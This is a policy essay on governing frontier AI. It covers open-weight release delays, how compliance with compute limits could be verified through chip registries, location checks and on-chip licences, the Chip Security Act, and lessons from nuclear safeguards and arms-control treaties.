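A delay reduces harm only if people use it to prepare. Suppose a hospital group needs nine months (an invented figure) to secure its computers after a closed model first shows a new hacking ability.

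| When the hospital starts work | Open-weight model follows after 6 months | Open-weight model follows after 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| When the closed model appears | Exposed for 3 months | Exposed for 1 month |
| When the open-weight model appears | Exposed for 9 months | Exposed for 9 months |

Two extra months shorten the exposure by two-thirds if the hospital starts at once, but don't shorten it at all if the hospital waits. AISI describes the gap as time in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. In Uren's (2026) interpretation, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, accepted in a June warning that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. If so, preparation matters more than trying to extend the delay.

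Defenders' preparation has to include changes that make them permanently faster. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. A few more months without such a model would have helped Firefox users only if the browser's developers had used those months to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

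Sceptics doubt that the danger is so urgent. According to Epoch AI, they argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI could monitor and block its users. Its launch is little guide to what would happen if anyone could download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards.

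Delay also harms defenders, because they use open-weight models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. His objection is strongest for organisations with old software and few technical staff, which may be unable to use a better defensive tool when they get one.

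All this evidence concerns hacking. Vaccines and other defences against a new pathogen may take much longer to prepare than a software update, so a delay of a few months could help less against biological threats.

### Whether the rules bind only the law-abiding

Critics of regulation often say that it burdens people who obey the law without restraining those who don't. This is largely true of criminals and terrorists, because compute rules affect them only through the developers whose models they use.

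The claim that controls may miss evaders is much weaker for a company that breaks the law to save time or money, because it has offices, employees and bank accounts and needs a large training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a modelling study, found that a well-funded developer could exceed some existing thresholds without one large data centre, though costs would rise steeply with scale. Enforcement would therefore be imperfect, but a company with a business to lose still has good reason to comply.

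An American compute threshold places no duty on a hostile state's developers, such as a Chinese military laboratory. Export controls do hinder the states they target, although smuggling makes the controls less effective.

Developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai do not fit easily into either group. They may not want to help criminals, but American law cannot stop them from publishing a model. If the United States had banned open-weight releases in November 2026, it would have kept Ergo off the market, but anyone could still have downloaded the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ban would have hurt American developers and their customers while barely affecting criminals.

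A joint ban by the United States and China would avoid this problem. It would also be easier to check than a limit on training, because a public release is visible to both governments.

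## How compliance with compute limits could be checked

Outsiders can see that a developer has released a model, but they can't see the training, which happens in private buildings. The threshold laws now in force rely on developers' own figures, and none caps the size of a training run. A cap would need verification, in which one party checks that another is following a rule.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare enforcing a compute limit to collecting income tax. Legislators define taxable income, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors later look for people who paid too little. Similarly, a regulator would set a limit on compute, cloud companies or the chips themselves would block larger runs, and inspectors would look for breaches.

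Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP and a developer declares a run of 9 × 10^25. The developer plans to use 20,000 H100s at one site for 130 days, with each chip performing 400 trillion operations per second, the rate Meta achieved for Llama 3.

### Registering the chips and the run

The regulator first needs to know who holds the chips. A registry would give every advanced chip an identifier and record each transfer from the factory to the scrapyard. Ansari, who surveyed 20 hardware-based ways to monitor, verify and enforce rules on compute, notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so registration would have to begin in only a few places.

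A registry shows who should have a chip, but not whether they still have it or what it is being used for. It also misses chips sold before the registry began. A smuggler might copy a chip's identifier onto another chip. Identifiers based on tiny manufacturing differences would be harder to copy, but researchers are still studying them.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Cloud companies would check for this notification before providing a large cluster. The board considers the scheme technically feasible. But the cloud companies' check would not cover developers that own their chips, and others could avoid it by renting from a cloud company in a country outside the scheme.

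A customer could also split a training run between several cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that training the open-weight model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory have passed as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Cloud companies could check customers' identities and count their chip-hours, with a warning when a customer approached the limit. To catch a split run, they would have to share those counts with each other or with a regulator.

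### Keeping records during the run

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bill should show about 62.5 million chip-hours for a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the declared speed. The developer would need to explain a much larger total.

Software can also estimate whether a cluster is training a model from its power use, its network traffic and how busy its chips are. In tests on ten model designs, such software recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy. That could still produce many false alarms. If 10 clusters in 1,000 were training models and the software was wrong 5 percent of the time about both kinds, it would flag about 50 clusters that were not training models, along with 9 or 10 that were. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested these methods against customers who disguise their work. Network traffic is also harder to recognise when machines rarely exchange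 updates, as in the training of INTELLECT-1, where they did so only once every 38 minutes.

Billing records and network traffic do not show which model the chips trained. To make this checkable, the developer could save copies of the model's parameters at regular intervals while the chips recorded a signed digital fingerprint of each copy. An inspector could rerun a short stretch of training from one copy and check that it led to the next copy. This would be good evidence that the declared run happened as described, but it would not rule out a second run on other chips. Researchers have not yet found a version of this method that is both efficient and provably secure.

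Chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they were designed for debugging, and a dishonest operator might be able to alter the results. The H100 also has a trusted execution environment, which isolates a computation from the machine's owner and can sign a statement about the software that ran. Ansari reported that, as of April 2026, this did not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, such as frontier training runs.

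### Comparing the records with power use

Inspectors can compare the developer's records with the electricity the site uses. The 20,000 chips and their servers should draw about 25.5 megawatts, excluding cooling. If the site used twice as much, the inspectors would look for undeclared chips. Satellite and infrared images can also reveal large undeclared sites. But a climate simulation can use as much power as a training run, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm.

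The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests fitting existing machines with power meters and network monitors that can detect tampering and send their readings to inspectors. Regulators would not have to wait for new chips, but these devices cannot show what is happening inside a chip.

Suppose the meters show that the cluster ran for 160 days instead of 130. The amount of training this represents depends on how hard the chips worked:

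| Share of peak speed achieved | Operations in 160 days |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | 8.2 × 10^25 |
| 33 percent | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| 40 percent (the declared rate) | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 50 percent | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The developer might say that technical faults had slowed the chips to 33 percent of their peak speed, and this could be true. But the developer could also have kept training at the declared speed and broken the limit. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak speed, so the meters and the chip count are consistent with either possibility.

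### Requesting access and reaching a finding

The regulator would ask for the training logs to check whether the developer had kept to the compute limit. It could estimate the total compute separately with the 6ND formula, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. Inspectors could also rerun part of the training to measure how fast it runs. If the developer did not want to hand over the model's parameters, the inspectors could rerun it in a data centre that both sides had secured.

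AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors in laboratories and data centres, where they could question staff and examine the hardware. It argues that this would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved run, which is convincing only for sites the inspectors know about. Inspection requires no new technology, but it needs many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

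A whistleblower could reveal a secret site or falsified logs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes whistleblower protection among its four main approaches, along with software records, hardware checks and audits by people. But a tip can be mistaken or malicious, so it is better treated as a reason to inspect than as proof. A lack of tips also doesn't show that a developer is honest, particularly in a country that punishes people who speak to foreigners.

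The regulator might find that the run stayed within the limit, that it broke the limit, or that the developer had not provided enough evidence to tell. The law should specify a penalty for withholding evidence. Otherwise a developer that had broken the limit would do best to refuse access to its logs.

### Which tools are ready

Ansari rates the readiness of each tool, and some tools appear at more than one level because a simple version is easier to build than a secure one. The main ratings are:

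| Readiness | Monitoring and verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, basic recognition of training, inspections | Refusal of cloud service, export controls, reporting duties |
| Needs engineering | Customer checks, chip registries, software location checks, recognition of disguised training | Limits on the networks that connect clusters |
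| Needs research | Secure operation counters, training records that inspectors can rerun, protected environments for large runs | Licences and off-switches on the chip |
| Speculative | Cryptographic approval of each run by several parties | Communication limits built into chips |

A national regulator can begin with the tools in the first row because it can demand records and punish people who falsify them. Rival states would want evidence that did not depend on trusting each other's companies, and the tools that could best provide it still need research. Ansari cites one estimate that secure mechanisms on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

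Deployment could be faster if every new chip included the mechanism, because at the present growth rate most of the world's computing power would be in new chips within about a year. But every major chip designer, including those in China, would have to cooperate. The technology may also not work. The experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed about whether hardware checks could ever satisfy rival states. The most optimistic thought large-scale production would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

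### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check uses the time a chip takes to answer a message to estimate how far away the chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Beijing is roughly 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Beijing would take at least 30 milliseconds. An answer within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was less than 1,500 kilometres away.

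A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because a busy network can delay the answer from a nearby chip. A chip with no internet connection sends no answer, so the regulator would have to send an inspector or treat the chip as missing. A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rented a chip in Malaysia, the chip would still appear to be where it should be.

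The software version of this check could be fairly cheap. Ansari cites an analysis that proposes using several dozen servers and estimates that the system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. That is very little compared with the scale of smuggling that Nanos and colleagues estimate.

Congress is close to requiring checks on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department write a rule requiring either location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the act and related bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose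 approval the plan needed. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of December 4, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

The act might not lead to location checks, however. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who knew when inspectors were coming could move or replace chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice for this reason. The department could fix the problem by requiring surprise audits.

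The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia told him privately that it could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the company never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account addresses only part of the industry's objection, because a location system that can be built might still be unreliable against smugglers.

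On November 30, Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to Faisal, the software can track processors for American government audits. This should help the government check customers that cooperate, but it is less useful for finding chips that smugglers bought through other companies. The government would also be relying on a seller that loses revenue when controls become stricter.

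### Licences enforced on the chip

A chip could also enforce a limit directly. A regulator would give it a signed licence for a certain number of operations, and the chip would stop or slow down once it had used them up. In one proposal that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence would run at 1 percent of its normal speed. For the declared run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, each of the 20,000 chips would be licensed for 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP. If the licences worked, the regulator would no longer need to find out what the cluster did in its extra 30 days.

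The regulator would still have to connect the licences to a particular training run. If chips elsewhere had unused allowances for ordinary work, the developer might combine those allowances to continue the training. The regulator cannot tell from a limit on one chip's operations whether those operations went towards one model or several.

Petrie's design, which Ansari discusses, would put about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each controlling something the chip needs to work. At 40,000 transistors per block, the blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that each block would have to be larger to resist attack. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case to supervise the chip, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

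Security researchers have good reason to doubt that such locks would hold, because the owner has the chip and can attack it for as long as necessary. The owner could, for example, measure the chip's power use to discover a secret key, or disturb its voltage at the moment it checks a licence. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's protected environment for ordinary processors.

Ansari replies that the lock does not have to be perfect. A company trying to avoid the rules would mostly use software attacks, which existing technology can resist. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably break into individual chips, but breaking into thousands would be impractical. Inspectors could also open a sample of chips and look for damage. Ansari assumes that each chip has to be attacked separately, but a state could instead insert a hidden weakness during design or manufacture and compromise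 a whole production run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board therefore wants several countries to jointly audit the hardware and software.

Whoever controls the licences could also use them against other countries. A government is unlikely to build its hospitals or armed forces around chips that the United States can switch off. One answer is to require several governments to approve a licence or a shutdown, but Ansari found no detailed design for such a system. Even supporters of on-chip rules doubt that states would accept a fully automatic version, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

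A location check raises the same concern to a lesser degree, because it reveals where a chip is but does not control it. Regulators could therefore adopt location checks without committing to remote off-switches.

### The strictest proposal

MIRI has proposed the strictest published plan, an international halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and require the registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. MIRI thinks the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, although better algorithms could weaken it. It acknowledges that the plan lacks political support.

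People could keep using existing AI applications, and nobody would have to register a home computer. Sixteen H100s cost about $544,000 at release, so the registration rule would not apply to most small businesses either. But a university laboratory with three eight-chip servers would have to register.

The monitoring rule would affect more people. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 18 days on 16 H100s at the speed Meta achieved, and costs about $14,000 if the chips are rented at $2 an hour each. A doctoral student with a modest grant could therefore have to declare an experiment. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1-405B with the usual amount of compute, about 1 percent of what its original training used, would also be well above the monitoring limit.

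The ban would apply to training runs costing roughly $1.4 million or more. It would have stopped Llama 3.1-405B and Kimi K2.5, which used 38 times and almost six times the compute limit, respectively. A company could not legally build a new competitor to today's leading models by ordinary training.

The limits are low so that an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to complete a banned run, by which time someone would probably have noticed it or the hardware would be out of date. But a hundred such clusters working together could finish in 18 days if they lost no time exchanging data. The coalition would have to look for both large clusters and groups of small ones, which would expose more ordinary users to monitoring.

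### Checking inference

A government might also want to limit how much an organisation runs a model, for example to restrict the number of AI agents doing research. Inference takes about two operations per active parameter per token. A model with 100 billion active parameters that processes a trillion tokens a day therefore uses about 2 × 10^23 FLOP daily, or 10^25 in 50 days. This can match the compute used in a large training run, but it is spread over millions of separate requests that the provider can send to different sites.

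Cloud providers can already measure much of this. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds that the major commercial services count the tokens in each request, including those a model uses for reasoning, and link requests to a customer's account. Most also record the region that served a request. But the region shows where the provider sent the request, not which physical chips answered it. A customer could also spread work across many accounts or services to keep the total on each one small.

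The regulator would also want to know which model produced an answer. A provider could run the model in a trusted execution environment that signs a statement about the software. Ansari expects that making this work for commercial services will take two or three years of engineering. A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model or the question, is probably five to ten years away. Ansari assigned the 20 ratings alone, but a second person checked seven of them, agreeing on five and differing by one level on the other two.

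Inspectors cannot always tell inference from training by looking at the hardware. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into generating answers, which looks like serving customers. A company could declare that a cluster is for inference and then use some of its answers for training, and the power meters might show nothing unusual. Inspectors could account for all the cluster's operations and check that none were used to update a model's parameters, but that would require secure records from the chips.

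Inspecting the requests themselves would be more informative, but they can contain medical questions or company secrets. Providers also limit how long they keep them. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can exclude their content altogether. An inspector who arrived three months later might find a bill for a billion tokens but be unable to see what the model had done with them. Keeping everything for longer would help the inspector but would also create a large store of private information for thieves to target.

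None of these records exist when someone runs an open-weight model on their own few dozen chips without telling anyone. To find every such installation, a regulator would need the kind of registration MIRI proposes, or something stricter.

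## How nuclear controls are built and how compute compares

Supporters of compute limits often point to nuclear arms control as evidence that governments can restrain a dangerous technology and check that others do the same. The term covers two separate systems. One checks that countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and the other limits the weapons of countries that have them. Panda and James McKeon observe in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that people who borrow nuclear ideas for AI often move freely between the two.

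### Inspections of civilian material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, called safeguards, to detect in time whether a country is diverting material from its civilian nuclear programme to weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they work. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and requires its power stations and other facilities to keep accounts. Inspectors then visit to count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the stored material. For the most sensitive materials, the IAEA aims for a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion from a declared site.

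The standard IAEA agreement concentrates on sites that countries declare, which makes secret ones harder to find. After Iraq came close to building a bomb at undeclared facilities, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it let inspectors visit many more places and wipe surfaces to check for stray nuclear particles. The IAEA has little power to punish a country that cheats. It reports serious cases to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what to do.

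### Limits between rivals

Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited missiles, bombers and warheads. The two countries checked each other without an international agency, at first by satellite. Under later treaties they also exchanged lists of weapons and their locations, and sent inspectors to check the lists. At three missile plants, teams of 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and examined anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic forces, expired in February 2026, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes.

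The difference matters for AI because the two systems suit different countries. If Brazil promised not to train models above 10^26 FLOP, international inspectors could check its data centres much as the IAEA checks reactors. A mutual limit between the United States and China would be closer to a missile treaty, because each country would be checking its strongest competitor and would want to gather its own evidence.

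### The treaty bargain and the export rules

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology and can get help with it.

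Only the countries without nuclear weapons therefore have to accept full inspections. Under an AI treaty built the same way, inspectors would check Brazil's data centres closely but could leave out those of the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute.

Exporting countries do much to enforce the bargain. Article III of the treaty bars members from supplying nuclear material, or the equipment to process it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under IAEA safeguards. Exporting countries coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have generally required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not just the imported items. The group also lists dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools, that could help someone make a bomb. Its guidelines are not legally binding, so each government has to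 apply them through its own export licences.

A country that refuses inspections has trouble buying what it needs for nuclear power. American chip controls don't offer access in exchange for inspections, because they depend mostly on the buyer's nationality.

### How much is enough for a weapon

Inspectors can't account for every gram, so the IAEA has to decide how much missing material matters. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to at least 20 percent in highly enriched uranium.

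Detection also has to come before the country can finish a weapon, so the IAEA bases the interval between inspections on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. The interval is typically one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

A compute treaty might treat 10^26 FLOP as its significant quantity. Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of that size in 90 days, or 7.776 × 10^6 seconds, on H100s working at 40 percent of their peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second:

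10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 32,500 chips

A developer with fewer chips can complete the same run by taking longer:

| H100s | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years |
| 16,250 | 180 days |
| 32,500 | 90 days |
| 325,000 | 9 days |
| 1.7 million (OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025) | Less than 2 days |

These times assume that clusters of every size are equally efficient.

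A nuclear bomb needs a critical mass, which is enough material in the right arrangement to sustain a chain reaction. A country with half the necessary plutonium can't make up for the rest by waiting. Compute has no critical mass, so a developer with half as many chips can do the same training run in twice the time. Legislators chose the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and no physical change at that point makes a model dangerous.

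Timely detection is also harder to copy for compute. An inspector who came once a month would have at least two chances to catch a 90-day training run before it finished, but could miss a nine-day run. A regulator of the largest developers would need continuous monitoring or advance notice of each run. The IAEA has a milder version of this problem. Baker reports criticism that its inspection intervals are out of date because modern plants enrich uranium faster, and the agency now makes some unannounced visits to those plants.

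### Comparing compute and uranium

AI chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like uranium itself, because they do the processing and can be reused. A data centre then corresponds to an enrichment plant, and a trained model to the enriched uranium. People who compare AI with nuclear technology usually match chips with uranium and training with enrichment.

| | Nuclear material | Compute |
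|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few countries can enrich uranium or separate plutonium | Few companies can make advanced chips |
| Civilian use | Mainly power, medicine and research | Most industries |
| Visibility | Emits radiation and leaves traces | Large clusters use a lot of power |
| Ownership | Governments run weapons programmes | Companies train most leading models |
| Copying the product | Every weapon needs its own material | A copy of a model costs almost nothing |
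| Quantity needed | Roughly constant | Falls every year |

Chips look easier to control than nuclear goods if one counts suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, whereas plutonium remains usable for far longer, so a country that stockpiles chips still depends on its suppliers.

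The concentration may not last. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that China could eventually learn to make advanced chips, whereas nuclear technology depends on finite minerals from a limited number of places. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because uranium ore is fairly common and the main obstacle to a bomb is enriching uranium or making plutonium, which a determined country can also learn to do.

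Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, which helps them distinguish civilian from military use. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 percent, far below the level normally used in weapons. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes a sharp line between civilian and military programmes, but it goes too far in calling reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, unique to bomb-making, because some countries do it to make reactor fuel. Centrifuges that produce reactor fuel can also produce bomb material. By contrast, no instrument can show whether an AI training run will produce a model that helps chemists design medicines or one that helps terrorists make nerve agents, and a single model might do both.

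Countries would also give up more under strict limits on AI than under strict limits on nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and many countries manage without it. Few governments would accept going without AI.

Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, which helps officials detect them at borders and in buildings. Long after enrichment machines have gone, particles on a wall can reveal that someone enriched uranium there. A chip holds no such trace of the models it has trained, unless someone kept records. Power use can reveal a large cluster while it is running, but not what it is computing.

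Companies built 51 of the notable AI models released in 2023 and governments built two, according to a count cited by Klyman and Piliero. Governments have always controlled nuclear weapons programmes much more directly. Private ownership does not rule out inspections, since private companies run many nuclear power stations and governments make them keep accounts of their nuclear material for the IAEA. Concern about commercial secrecy can still prevent an agreement. Belfield writes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

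Private ownership also gives company leaders unusual power. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares a chief executive's decision to release a model with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The harm from a release is less direct, because it depends on what users do with the model, but in both cases one person's decision can put millions at risk.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest when it comes to copying the finished product. Someone who has a model's parameters can use the model without training it, whereas someone who has the design of a nuclear weapon still has to obtain the plutonium or uranium, which is the hardest part of making one. In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that Gibbons quotes, Panda and Christopher LaRoche write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful and widely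 usable AI model.

In the uranium comparison, publishing a model is like giving everyone a supply of enriched uranium that never runs out. AI controls modelled on nuclear controls would therefore need rules on releasing models and protecting them from theft, as well as a way to count chips.

The IAEA's "significant quantities", its estimates of how much nuclear material is enough for a bomb, have stayed the same for decades, but the training compute needed for a given capability falls every year. If it falls threefold annually, then in three years a capability that takes 32,500 H100s 90 days to produce today will take about 1,200 H100s the same time. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, the IAEA's figure would drop from 8 kilograms to 0.3 in three years. Inspectors would have to look for smaller amounts in more places each year, and stocks once too small for a bomb would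 become large enough for one.

### Whether countries would accept inspections

Baker nevertheless finds grounds for optimism in the nuclear record. Baker reviewed nonproliferation agreements, American–Soviet arms limits and test bans, and found that the strongest verification system for each type of agreement had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors did. The record is limited because it contains only a few known attempts at serious violations and would not include undiscovered ones.

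Baker then considered how checks on AI chips might face the same political obstacles. Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, for example, although nearly all countries have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Inspectors working near sensitive equipment might also learn secrets, a risk that countries accepted in the nuclear case.

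Verification need not be prohibitively expensive either. The IAEA spent about $150 million on it in 2022, roughly what 4,400 H100 chips cost at release. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The estimate excludes any increase in chip prices or loss of speed from added security features. Baker thinks further research could keep these effects acceptable.

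Nuclear verification also grew in stages. The IAEA's early safeguards applied mainly to research reactors and small power reactors, and later extended to all the nuclear material in a country. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand quickly if they became more worried.

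The argument depends on chips that can prove how their owners have used them without revealing private data. Three years later, Ansari's survey found that the mechanisms best suited to this still needed research. Baker also acknowledged that governments might be less willing to pay for AI inspections because AI security was a fairly low priority. That may have changed since 2023, but a government willing to regulate AI at home may still refuse to admit foreign inspectors.

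### An agency and a treaty for AI

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and supported by a treaty. It would have a dual mandate like the IAEA's, setting safety standards and checking compliance while also helping countries benefit from AI, for example by sharing research and building up their computing infrastructure. Countries that gained from membership would have more reason to tolerate inspections.

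The treaty, which Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, would adapt the NPT's export condition. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found to be following its rules. A country that fell out of compliance could lose access and later regain it. Belfield would introduce the system gradually:

1. Give each advanced chip an identifier and record its transfers. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft, would be enough to start.
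2. Hold the last registered owner responsible if a chip goes missing, and audit owners at random.
3. Require security features on the chips.
4. Withhold advanced chips from countries that do not take part.

Unlike the present American controls, this system would reward a country for adopting safeguards.

Critics say that governments don't agree on the dangers of AI the way they agreed on nuclear dangers after Hiroshima. Belfield replies that testing new models can produce evidence they might agree on. Another objection is that AI is intangible software. Belfield answers that frontier training needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. That answer applies to training but not to a finished model that people can download.

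Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, divide countries into haves and have-nots, and possibly antagonise China. In 2024, Belfield judged that relatively few chips were being diverted, but that judgment is hard to defend given Epoch AI's later estimate of smuggling into China. Belfield expects the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China. Such an agency could spread common standards among its members, but it could not reassure the United States and China about each other.

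The treaty would also be hard to enforce against the United States, which could hardly lose access to chips that its own companies design and its allies help make. American participation would depend on whether the government was willing to accept the treaty's limits.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes a similar bargain. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. According to Hatz, participating countries would commit to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and limit non-participating countries' access to essential inputs such as chips.

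Sharing benefits is harder with chips than with nuclear fuel. A supplier can provide low-enriched uranium that runs a power station but can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. An H100 that a hospital buys for medical research could also help train a dangerous model if linked to enough others. Cloud access may be a better equivalent of reactor fuel, because the supplier keeps the chips and can cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

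### The case against the nuclear model

AI Frontiers' essay rejects these proposals. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. It cites smuggled Nvidia chips as evidence that computing power fails this test. Better algorithms, it adds, could reduce the need for such chips. Countries will also have less reason to seek access to the restricted chips if freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military uses.

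The authors also argue that a country's first nuclear weapon transforms its strategic position, even if the weapon is old and crude, whereas a better AI model usually gives its owner only somewhat more power than a worse one. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage.

Gradual gains from added compute make it harder to decide what a treaty should forbid, but they could also make cheating less dangerous. Hiding enough plutonium for one bomb makes a country a nuclear power, while secretly exceeding a compute limit by 10 percent may get it only a slightly better model. Inspectors of compute could then accept a larger margin of error, as long as they caught large violations. This reasoning fails if a small amount of extra compute could produce a sudden and decisive advance.

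The AI Frontiers essay argues that it would be better to build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero also favour rules on behaviour over attempts to contain AI. They cite a Cold War agreement that required American and Soviet ships to warn of dangerous manoeuvres, and suggest that countries could notify each other of large training runs or AI accidents. Such notices would be easier to negotiate than inspections, but a country that intended to cheat could withhold them.

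LaRoche and Panda argue in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. National rules would give inspectors something to check. A country whose regulator doesn't know who is training large models could hardly give an international agency an accurate declaration. But domestic rules alone would leave governments worried that their rivals were being less careful.

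### Learning from a poor match

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt nuclear deterrence theory to argue that countries might not try to build superintelligence if they expected rivals to sabotage the effort. The idea can help people think about how such a standoff would work, even though an attack on a data centre is very different from a nuclear war.

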